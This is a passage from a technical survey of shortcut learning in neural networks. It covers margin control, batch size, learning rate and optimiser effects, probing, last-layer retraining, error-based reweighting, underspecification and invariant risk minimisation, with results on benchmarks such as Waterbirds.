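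1. The maximum-margin weights are a sum of α_i·y_i·x_i over examples with a margin of exactly 1. Each y_i·x_i has a core value of 1, so the core weight c is the sum of the α_i. The squared length of the whole weight vector equals the same sum. (With five minority examples in the bird classifier, both are 0.174.)
2. The noise weights therefore have a squared length of at most c − c², which is never more than 1/4.
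3. If the shortcut contributes at least as much as the core feature, the noise has to supply the entire margin of 1 on an average minority example. This is possible only if the average of y_i times the noise, taken over the minority examples, has a squared length of at least 4.

With 298 noise numbers and about 100 minority examples, this squared length is about 3. The maximum-margin classifier for these data would therefore rely more on the core feature and get most new minority examples right. The trained model had not reached that classifier, even at a loss of 10⁻⁹, so much of its error must come from the shortcut's early lead and the slow approach to the final direction. This result does not contradict the theorem, which requires fewer minority examples or more inputs than this experiment had.

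### Controlling the margin

Puli and colleagues propose favouring uniform margins over large ones. A model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on the majority than on the minority, whereas the core feature can give every example the same margin. They prove that on their linear data, with fewer input dimensions than examples, the only classifier with equal margins uses the core feature alone.

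To encourage equal margins, they use four losses that are each lowest at a particular margin. One is spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores from Pezeshki and colleagues. They think equal margins explain its success better than gradient starvation does, because spectral decoupling also works on their linear data, where an assumption behind the starvation proof does not hold.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Toxic comments |
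|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic loss | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary loss, tuned without group labels | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, tuned without group labels | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

Each average comes from only two runs. The last two rows matter most in practice, because designers who do not know the shortcut cannot label the groups. The three other losses also beat the ordinary loss on all three tasks in both settings.

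The proof does not cover these networks, which have far more weights than training images. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal margins then no longer determine a single classifier. For example, the maximum-margin solution for the bird classifier with scratches already gives every training example a margin of 1, so evening out the margins would not change its reliance on the background.

Lim and colleagues, whose cluster model appeared earlier, tested the idea from another direction by making the penalty very strong. With a penalty of (λ/2)·f² on the score f, a large λ keeps all the scores close to zero. The logistic loss there is approximately log 2 − y·f/2, and adding the penalty gives

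(λ/2)·(f − y/(2λ))²,

apart from a constant. This is the squared loss with all the labels shrunk by the same factor. The trained weights shrink by that factor too, but the decision boundary is the one that the squared loss would produce.

In the earlier Waterbirds calculation with the squared loss, the background kept some weight to the end, and increasing the penalty does not change the ratio of that weight to the bird's. Lim and colleagues confirmed the effect with a small ReLU network and four clusters of points. As they raised the penalty λ from 0.1 to 1, the network's boundary under the logistic loss moved to the boundary under the squared loss. The squared-loss boundary did not change with λ. They conclude that a preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

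The two groups reach different conclusions partly because their core features differ. In Puli and colleagues' data the core feature is exactly +1 or −1, so least squares puts all the weight on it. In Lim and colleagues' clusters the core feature is noisy, so least squares also uses the shortcut. Margin control can remove reliance on a shortcut that adds nothing to prediction on the training distribution, but it should not be expected to remove reliance that improves prediction. A network that recognises birds imperfectly will have both kinds of reliance.

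### Small batches

Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from all the training examples, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch. In *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) found that small batches and large learning rates reduce reliance on shortcuts, but full-batch descent does not and may increase it.

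*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) offers an intuition. Suppose huskies are the only animals photographed in snow. A batch without a snowy husky does not reinforce the link between snow and dogs, so training on such batches moves the weights away from that link. This cannot be the full explanation, because the gradients of random batches average to the full-batch gradient. With very small steps, random-batch and full-batch training would follow the same path.

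The difference comes from steps of finite size. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that with a small but finite learning rate ε, the average path of SGD stays close to that of continuous descent on a modified loss,

C(w) + (ε/4) × the average of ‖g_k‖²,

where C is the ordinary loss and g_k is the gradient on batch k. The average squared batch gradient equals the squared full gradient plus approximately V/b, where V is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next and b is the batch size. Full-batch descent has a similar extra term but without the variance. SGD therefore adds a penalty on disagreement between examples, with a strength proportional to ε/b.

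Gradients vary more across examples when the classifier relies on a shortcut. In the two-weight bird classifier with a minority share of 5%, a background weight of 2.94 gives gradients of size 0.05 on majority examples and 0.95 on minority examples, so the variance V is 0.086. If the shape has that weight instead, every example has a gradient of size 0.05 and V is only 0.0005, about 180 times smaller. The shape classifier already has the lower ordinary loss, and the variance term increases its advantage.

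Mirzaie and colleagues prove their result for a linear classifier with one perfect core feature and one amplified, imperfect shortcut. According to a published summary of *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, the theorems show that full-batch descent raises the shortcut's weight by an amount proportional to the learning rate, and that SGD adds a reduction proportional to the learning rate times the shortcut's amplification, divided by the batch size. SGD therefore ends up below the original weight only if the batch is small enough relative to the shortcut's amplification.

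The summary also lists the best worst-group accuracy from six learning rates at each batch size. On Waterbirds, it was 79.7% with batches of 8 and 68.2% with batches of 256. On coloured digits, it varied by only 3.7 percentage points across batch sizes. On a hair-colour task, it was 51.9% with batches of 16, 40.5% with 64 and 45.0% with 256, so it did not fall steadily as batches grew. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another gained less than two points from small batches. Choosing the learning rate by worst-group accuracy requires group labels, so a designer who is unaware of the shortcut could not choose it this way and might get lower accuracy from small batches.

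### Large learning rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues varied the learning rate across many datasets, network types and optimisers. Their image tasks included coloured digits, handwritten digits paired with photographs, and a new dataset with two digits side by side. The left digit determines the label, and a brighter digit on the right matches it in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained with larger learning rates generally did better on test images without the correlation. On the two-digit images, they also depended more on the dimmer left digit, according to estimates of how much each pixel influenced the answer.

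The same networks also lost less accuracy when the experimenters removed some units. Barsbey and colleagues report strong evidence that rare shortcuts, such as typical backgrounds, account for part of the benefit of large learning rates on ordinary image benchmarks.

They trace the effect to confident mistakes on minority examples. For such a mistake, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is close to its maximum magnitude of 1 (0.993 at a margin of −5), so a large learning rate produces a large change in the weights.

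Another reason, Puli and colleagues suggest, is that high learning rates and strong weight decay make training too unstable to build up large margins, and so act like margin control. In their hair-colour experiments, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points with the learning rate and weight decay. The best model had a loss of about 0.4 on both groups, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.7, or 67% confidence.

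The explanations could apply at different times, with confident mistakes mattering early in training and moderate margins later. But they imply different effects of batch size. If the variance penalty is responsible, raising the learning rate and the batch size by the same factor should leave the effect roughly unchanged, and a large learning rate should not help with full batches. If large steps work by keeping margins small, a large learning rate might help with full batches too.

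### Training as a game between examples

In the paper that proposed the formula for shortcut bias, Li and colleagues also argue that full-batch gradient descent favours shortcuts and SGD favours core features. They treat each training example as a player in a game that can guide the weights mainly through either a core subnetwork or a shortcut subnetwork. Its payoff is the fall in its own loss after a step, or zero if it was not in the batch.

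The payoffs depend on how much training each subnetwork has already received, w₁ for the core and w₂ for the shortcut, and on a number γ that measures how far each strategy also affects the other subnetwork. For γ = 0.3, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.2, their formulas give these values:

| Example's strategy | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.06 | −0.32 |
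| Shortcut | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Every example does best if they all use the core strategy. But with an even mixture of updates, an example gets 0.37 on average from the core strategy and 0.52 from the shortcut, so the shortcut is safer. The core strategy does better only if it accounts for over 58% of the update.

Under full-batch descent, every example faces the same mixture of strategies, and the shortcut's early lead keeps that mixture unfavourable to the core strategy. Small batches vary, so core examples sometimes make up most of a batch and get the highest payoff in the table. Li and colleagues prove that, under their rules for how examples change strategy, full-batch descent leads to the shortcut strategy in the long run, while SGD leads to the core strategy.

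The proof assumes the squared loss. It also assumes that separate core and shortcut subnetworks already exist, with no shared units and negligible influence through the connections between them. It therefore covers which subnetwork training strengthens, but not how a core subnetwork forms. Qiu and colleagues saw hidden units split into two largely separate groups, so the assumption of separate subnetworks is reasonable late in training, but much less so at the start.

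On coloured digits, Li and colleagues found that smaller batches, which make training more random, reduced shortcut bias, but adding random noise to the images increased it. They prove that sufficiently strong noise can completely hide a weaker pattern in the data's kernel while leaving a stronger one visible. If the shortcut is the stronger pattern, as colour probably is here, noise can hide the feature the model should learn instead.

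### What the comparison with full-batch descent means

Several proofs that networks learn shortcuts also use SGD. In the XOR theorem, SGD learns the shortcut first and then holds back the core feature. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) prove that a network trained by gradient descent, with or without random batches, separates examples by their spurious feature early in training. If that feature has little noise, it almost entirely determines the network's output on most examples.

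These proofs are compatible with the benefit of small batches, because "SGD reduces shortcuts" is a comparison with full-batch descent on the same data and loss. A network can learn the background first with both procedures and still rely on it less at the end with one. Even at the best batch size, the Waterbirds networks misclassified about a fifth of the images in their worst group.

The settings differ too. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* requires large batches and a small learning rate, which make the variance penalty weak. One of its simulations uses a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 5,000, so ε/b is 0.000002. Batches of 8 at the same learning rate would make this ratio 625 times larger.

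The XOR network also sees fresh examples at every step, whereas the benchmark networks train repeatedly on the same images. *Beyond Implicit Bias* compared these two settings on image and language data and found that, with fresh examples, the implicit bias of small batches gives no advantage, and their only benefit is that each step takes less computation. The experiments did not test shortcuts specifically, but they give a reason to doubt that the benefit of small batches carries over to a model that sees each example only once.

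### Muon and the strength of a feature

Changing the optimiser can change the order in which a network learns features. Muon, a recent optimiser that developers have used to train large language models, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix, which is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength (its singular value). SGD moves the weights further along the stronger directions, whereas Muon first sets all the nonzero strengths to approximately 1, so it moves the weights about equally far along each of those directions.

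*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified Muon on a two-layer linear network with small starting weights. Gradient descent learns the components of the target one at a time, and a component of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. The simplified Muon learns all the components at the same rate. Each layer's factor grows steadily and has to reach √s, so a component takes time proportional to √s. For components of strength 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger, while the simplified Muon takes half as long.

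To test this with a shortcut, they added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a location that depended on the digit. The pixel and the digit's shape both predicted the label perfectly, so the training signal could not separate them. A convolutional network trained with SGD relied on the shape for much longer than one trained with full Muon. When they moved the pixel to the location for a different digit, the SGD network more often gave the digit shown by the shape, and the Muon network more often gave the digit indicated by the pixel.

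They then varied the brightness of the pixel and recorded each network's best accuracy on digits without it. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. A faint pixel is a weaker feature than the digit, so SGD learns the digit first and relies almost entirely on it for a while. When the pixel is bright, SGD learns the pixel first. Muon learns both at once in either case, so it avoids relying only on the pixel but also misses the digit-only period that helps SGD when the pixel is faint.

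The measure overstates how well both optimisers would do in practice, especially SGD, because it uses results from the best point in training. Finding that point requires test images without the shortcut, and a designer who had such images could probably also use them to remove the shortcut.

Learning the strongest components first can also help a network find structure that different parts of its data share. In another experiment, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all linked by the same underlying rule, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted the training pairings perfectly. The network trained with SGD also got the other pairings right, while the one trained with the simplified Muon had memorised each training pairing separately.

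The order in which a network learns features depends on the batch size as well as the optimiser. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that Muon learns components in parallel with full batches, but that the noise of small batches restores sequential learning. An image transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet also learned more complex weights, by one measure, when the batches were larger.

The result can depend just as much on when a researcher measures it. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon et al., 2026) studies sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient after a small step uphill to avoid steep regions of the loss. It finds that this method can amplify weak features early in training and let strong ones dominate later. An analysis of where training would end after unlimited time misses the early stage, and designers may stop training during that stage.

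Several earlier papers concluded that Adam or Muon is more robust to spurious features than SGD. The pixel experiment reverses the ranking without changing the labels or how well either feature predicts them, so robustness to shortcuts cannot be a fixed property of an optimiser. Many of the standard tests use a shortcut that is large, bright or simple, such as the scenery behind a bird, so they should favour an optimiser that learns weak features as fast as strong ones. SGD could do better when the shortcut is a faint watermark on a medical scan, provided the disease is the stronger feature in the image.

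## Features a network holds but does not use

A network that labels a waterbird on land as a landbird may still have enough information in its inner layers to identify the bird. If so, the mistake comes from how the last layer combines the features, and fixing it may not require retraining the whole network. To check, researchers separately measure what the network represents in its activations (the numbers its layers compute for an input) and what it relies on to make its prediction.

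### Probes and interventions

A feature is decodable if a simple classifier can recover it from a network's activations. To test this, an experimenter freezes the network, records one layer's activations on labelled images, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from those activations. The probe is usually linear, so its accuracy on new images shows how well one more layer could extract the feature.

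Probe accuracy can mislead if the features occur together in the probe's own training data. With the usual Waterbirds pairing, a probe meant to detect the type of bird could score 95% by detecting the background instead, so experimenters use data in which every combination is equally common. High accuracy also does not prove that the network learned the feature in training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained probes on networks with random weights and recovered an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image network.

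Changing part of the input, such as by pasting a bird onto different scenery, measures how much a network relies on a feature. The replacement has to be chosen carefully so that it does not favor one class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture. If the digit is blacked out, a network may treat the blank as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

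The two measurements can give different results. Suppose, for example, that the last hidden layer holds one number b for the bird and another number g for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and the output is 0.5b + 2g. A probe recovers the bird perfectly from b. But the output always has the same sign as g, so changing the bird never changes the answer, and every minority image gets the wrong label. Swapping the two output weights would make every answer correct. Real networks can be close to this. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for an image is approximately the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

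They also trained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The first network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well as the second, but on ordinary images the background often influenced its predictions more than the bird did.

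Pretraining on ImageNet may have supplied much of that ability. Qiu and colleagues note that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights fail to learn the core feature at all.

### What happens to features the network does not need

Hermann and Lampinen made images of shapes with different colours and textures, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify them by one of these three properties. When the other two were unrelated to the label, training made the target property more decodable (unless it was already perfectly decodable) and the other two less decodable. Probes still recovered the unneeded properties at rates above chance, so training had not erased them.

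In another experiment, two properties each predicted the label perfectly. When these were colour and shape, colour became almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was less decodable than before training. When the properties were shape and texture, shape was more decodable than texture after training. In both pairs, the networks favoured the property that linear probes recovered more easily from untrained networks.

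One likely reason is that the last layer can use a linearly decodable feature from the first step, while other features become usable only after the hidden layers change. By then, learning the first feature has shrunk much of the gradient. If this is right, probing an untrained network is a way to estimate availability that takes little compute, though a ranking of three properties is a small test of it.

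The image experiments measured whether features could be decoded, but not whether the network relied on them. Hermann and Lampinen measured both on strings of bits that contained an easy feature, which a linear layer can extract, and a hard one, which requires an XOR. They tested reliance on each feature with data in which the other no longer predicted the label. They kept the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9, but the network already relied more on the easy feature when the easy feature's predictivity was 0.8.

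Probes recovered the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task. They recovered the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. When the network wasn't using the hard feature, it had apparently not computed it, so a new last layer could not have used it either. The training set had only 256 examples, which may have made the hard feature especially difficult to learn.

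### Retraining the last layer

When a network does hold the core feature, a new last layer may be enough to make it use that feature. Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Assemble a small set of examples in which all the groups are the same size.
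4. Run these examples through the frozen layers and fit a new last layer to the activations by logistic regression.

They built the balanced set from validation images by keeping all of the smallest group and sampling the other groups down to the same size. They repeated this with ten random samples and averaged the resulting weights. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushed many of them to zero.

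The table gives worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. In the sentence task, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words such as "never" are the shortcut. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed alongside Waterbirds, concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
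|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Last-layer retraining roughly matches Group DRO, although it changes only one layer and needs far fewer group labels. It lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points, as expected from giving up a feature that helps on most examples.

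Balanced data has this effect because of the shape of the logistic loss. The shortcut raises majority margins by some amount γ_s and lowers minority margins by the same amount. When the groups are the same size, reversing the sign of γ_s leaves the average loss unchanged. The loss is also convex in γ_s, so its minimum is at γ_s = 0. The new layer that minimizes the loss therefore ignores the shortcut, however well the network has learned the core feature.

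Qiu and colleagues looked for this change in the weights of their networks trained on bits, in which separate groups of hidden units had learned the core feature and the shortcut. With parities, retraining on balanced data reduced the average output weight from 1.53 to 0.57 for core units and from 0.97 to 0.01 for shortcut units. With staircase functions, the average fell from 1.38 to 0.17 for core units and from 0.77 to 0.01 for shortcut units. On their account, retraining works by shrinking the output weights of the shortcut units until those units hardly affect the score.

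The evidence for separate subnetworks is weaker in image models. For Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. They found 135 units with large weights for the bird, 72 for the background and only 6 for both. But two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the 1,622 units active before retraining, would also share 6 on average (135 × 72 / 1,622). In the hair-colour task, the same calculation predicts about 14 shared units, and they found 12. The small overlap is therefore what chance would produce. Retraining does not require separate units, since a linear layer can cancel a feature by giving opposite weights to units that carry it.

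### Is it the retraining or the balance?

Some earlier work found that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar effect in the parity task, where retraining on the original mixture raised the ratio of core to shortcut weights from 1.6 to 3.6. These results suggested that retraining might favour core features even without balanced data.

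Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the balance of the training and retraining data while keeping the number of examples fixed. Retraining gave significant gains over ordinary training only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data. On Waterbirds and toxic comments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained on equally balanced data. The new layer was still far from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps, and the margins did not predict accuracy well. Both results count against the explanation Hill and colleagues had first suspected, that the layer benefits from converging to that classifier.

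They used no penalty on the weights, whereas Qiu and colleagues report gains from unbalanced data with a heavy penalty. The penalty may explain part of the difference.

Hill and colleagues argue that methods which appear to work without group labels often balance the groups indirectly. For example, automatic feature reweighting retrains the last layer, weighting each example in proportion to exp(−γp), with a correction for class sizes. Here p is the first network's probability for the correct label and γ is a setting. If p is 0.95 for majority examples and 0.05 for minority examples, a γ of about 3.3 gives each minority example 19 times the weight of a majority example. The two groups then have equal total weight if the minority makes up 5% of the data.

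### When the last layer is not enough

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, built a task in which a network could classify the training images without learning part of the core feature. Each image combined one of two handwritten digits with a photograph of a car, truck, cat or dog, and the label named the object in the photograph. In training, one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. A network could therefore use the digit to narrow the answer to two classes, and then only had to tell a vehicle from an animal.

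On test images with every combination of digit and photograph, the network was 49.2% accurate. It confused vehicles with animals in only about 3% of cases, but when the digit was misleading, it labeled 99% of dogs as cats. Retraining the last layer on data with every combination raised accuracy to 68.1%, which closed about half of the gap to the 87.8% reached by a network trained on the photographs alone. The network had kept the distinction it needed between vehicles and animals, but its last hidden layer apparently held much less information about the differences between cars and trucks, or cats and dogs.

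Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit using images that placed a digit above another picture. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, ordinary networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Probes could still recover the lower picture with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, probes recovered all three kinds of picture almost as well as they did from a network trained without the shortcut. So minority examples can be enough to make a network learn the core feature even when they are only 1% of the training images, though the network may not rely on that feature much.

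Retraining the last layer also only partly reduces the bias of ImageNet classifiers towards texture. On images whose shape and texture matched different classes, ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with their usual textures removed. Training the whole network on those images gives 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

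### Using a first network's mistakes

Other repairs retrain the whole network and try to find the minority examples automatically. Many of them work only if networks learn shortcuts first, so their results also test that theory.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a network for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network on the same data, with those examples repeated many times. If the first network has learned only the background, it will misclassify the images whose background is misleading.

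This raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on hair colour. It also rose by 4.7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 11.9 points on toxic comments.

The first network's mistakes also included many images from outside the minority groups. On Waterbirds, it misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but the rates that Liu and colleagues report imply that about 53% of all its mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Waterbirds are the rarer class, and the first network had not learned them well. The images from outside the minority groups were useful, since removing them lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing every mistake with a random image from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. The number of examples from each group mattered, not which examples they were, which fits Hill and colleagues'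 finding about balance.

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but it needs them on a validation set to choose the number of epochs and repetitions. When Liu and colleagues chose these by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.5%. Group labels on 119 validation images were enough to restore the full benefit.

### Where early mistakes mislead

Qiu and colleagues used staircase functions to test the assumption that the shortcut comes first. With three bits, the label is the sign of

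x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The label equals x₁ when x₂ is +1 and −x₁x₃ when x₂ is −1. In the second case it agrees with x₁ half the time, so x₁ alone gives the right label in 75% of cases. A parity has no such partial rule, because no smaller set of its bits gives any information about the label.

Suppose the core feature and the shortcut are both three-bit staircases on separate bits, and the minority share is 10%. The next table shows which examples a first network would get wrong under different early rules.

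| Rule the first network has learned | Examples it gets wrong | Minority share among them |
|---|---|---|
| The whole shortcut | 10% | 100% |
| First bit of the shortcut | 30% | 25% |
| First bit of the core feature | 25% | 10% |

Only a network that has learned the whole shortcut and none of the core feature misclassifies exactly the minority group. If it has instead learned the first bit of the core feature, minority examples are no more common among its mistakes than in the data as a whole, so repeating the misclassified examples does not balance the groups. The staircase networks learned both features in parallel, so they made a mix of the two kinds of mistake.

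Qiu and colleagues trained on 60,000 examples with a 14-bit core staircase and a 10-bit shortcut. They compared the examples that Just Train Twice selected with the true minority group, dividing the number of examples in both sets by the number in at least one. This score stayed below 0.5 throughout training. Even with the best group that any of their tested methods inferred, the second network's worst-group accuracy was 42%. It was 53% on paired photographs with cats and dogs as the core feature and cars and trucks as the shortcut.

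Balanced last-layer retraining did better on the staircases, raising accuracy on balanced data from 78% to 81%. Training on balanced data from the start gave 88%. Qiu and colleagues argue that Just Train Twice succeeds on the usual benchmarks because the shortcuts in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features.

### Selecting a small training set

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, separately measure the difficulty of each example's shortcut and core feature. They first train a network to exaggerate the shortcut by increasing the weight of the lowest-loss examples after each epoch. They then freeze it and train a second network, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's scores.

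The addition makes the second network learn from what the first got wrong. If the first network has learned only the background, as well as it can be learned, the second network's initial gradients match those of the two-weight bird classifier after its background weight stopped growing. The majority and minority groups contribute equally to these gradients, so the method balances the groups without any labels.

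Fazla and Hashemi use an example's average loss over training to estimate how much a network has to memorise it. A high loss in the first network suggests that the shortcut is misleading on that example, and a high loss in the second suggests that the core feature is difficult. They select the examples on which the shortcut seems misleading, fill any remaining places with examples of varied core difficulty, and train a new network on the selection in the ordinary way.

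| Training data for Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All images, with the two classes balanced | 81.2% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% |
| 10% chosen by the two scores | 91.9% |
| Random 10% with equal groups, using group labels | 92.7% |

Ten percent of Waterbirds is about 480 images, twice the number of minority images, so a selection of this size can include every minority image and still be balanced. The method does almost as well as selection with group labels, which again suggests that most of the gain comes from balance. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. On coloured digits with a minority share of 0.5%, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 83.4%.

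Fazla and Hashemi report using no group labels for training or validation, but their analysis assumes that β_s(1 − 2m) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and core features and m is the minority share. At a minority share of 5%, the shortcut must be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. If the core feature were stronger than the shortcut, the first network would learn it instead, and the two scores would measure the wrong things. All four benchmarks are image datasets, so the results do not show how the method handles a staircase.

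### Removing what the network has already learned

Balancing cannot help when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly, because there are no minority examples on which the shortcut fails. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) instead trains a series of networks on the same data and prevents each one from using the main features of the earlier ones.

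After each network converges, Yunis splits every weight matrix into directions ordered by strength and stores the strongest few, typically three. The next network starts from new random weights. At every training step, the method removes all the directions stored so far from the network's gradients and weights, so the network has to fit the labels in some other way.

Yunis tested this on Shah and colleagues' paired digits and photographs. Replacing the digit with one from the other class made the early networks wrong nearly 100% of the time, while replacing the photograph had no effect. In later rounds, replacing the digit caused errors less than half the time, and replacing the photograph caused them more than 70% of the time. Muon, the optimiser that strengthens weaker directions, did not produce this change without the projection.

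Probes on the middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in the early networks and 69.3% in the later ones, a small increase given the spread of 3.9 points in the later figure. The early networks therefore held some information about the photographs without using it, and probe accuracy barely rose as the networks came to rely on the photographs more.

The later networks also made more errors on ordinary test images, because the method had removed most of the useful information about the digits. In larger image classifiers, the projection gave no clear improvement over training several networks from different random weights. Yunis suspects that the networks relearned the same features in different directions. Penalizing similarity between the networks' activations helped in these classifiers. The accuracy of a probe trained on a new image task rose from 29.8% to 35.7%.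 In language modelling, neither that penalty nor several others improved on independently trained networks.

The projection uses no group labels in training, but it produces a series of networks that rely on different features and fit the training labels equally well. Choosing the network that uses the photographs therefore still requires images in which the digit and the photograph indicate different labels, and someone who knows which of the two should determine the label.

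## When learned features match the intended target

If two features agree on every training input, as position and shape did for the stars and moons, no loss computed on those inputs can distinguish them. Which feature the model learns then depends on the training procedure's implicit bias or on outside knowledge that the designers can build into the architecture, a penalty on the weights or the choice of data.

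### Equal scores, different models

This problem can arise even when the features do not agree perfectly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They distinguish this from a conflict between predicting well in training and using the intended feature. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If the marks carry information that the rest of the image lacks, the best predictor on the training source has to use them. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the intended feature would score just as well, but training need not return that model.

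A standard model of epidemics shows the problem without a neural network. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.1 per day with β = 0.2 and D = 10, and also with β = 0.6 and D = 2, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But the first pair gives a peak with about 15% of the population infected at once, compared with about 1.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the initial value of D.

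D'Amour and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in genetics. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a linear model that predicts eye pressure can use any one variant from such a cluster. The researchers built 1,000 models that used different variants from these clusters. All did about equally well on new British patients, but their errors varied much more on patients from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' errors on the two groups was only 0.135, so British test data were almost no help in choosing a model for other patients.

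"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

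### Counterexamples in the data

The most direct way to separate two features is to add inputs on which they disagree. A handful is rarely enough, because a network can memorise them. In the earlier calculation, the maximum-margin classifier needed at least 25 such inputs before it favoured the bird feature.

The number of counterexamples required also depends on how noisy the core feature is. In the coloured-digit task, the digit's shape matches only 75% of the labels. Let m be the share of images whose colour points to the wrong label. When shape and colour disagree, the odds that the label matches the shape are 3m/(1 − m). The best classifier therefore follows shape in these cases only if m is above 25%, and ignores colour completely only if m is 50%. In the usual training data m is about 15%, so the best classifier follows colour when the two disagree, despite thousands of counterexamples.

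Counterexamples to one shortcut don't remove the others. Pasting birds onto new scenery leaves a watermark in the corner as predictive of the label as before. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, produces some counterexamples automatically. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as a way to remove features. Random changes of colour, for example, make colour less useful to the network. This helps when the alterations break the correlations that will change later, so the designers still need some idea of which correlations those are.

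### Several environments and a demand for invariance

Designers who cannot identify the shortcut may still know that their data come from several hospitals or countries. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed using this knowledge. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The difference suggests that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow, but shuffling all the data together, as is usual, discards this evidence.

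Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the environments separate. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e. A network Φ turns each input into a representation, and a classifier w turns the representation into a prediction. IRM minimises

the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,

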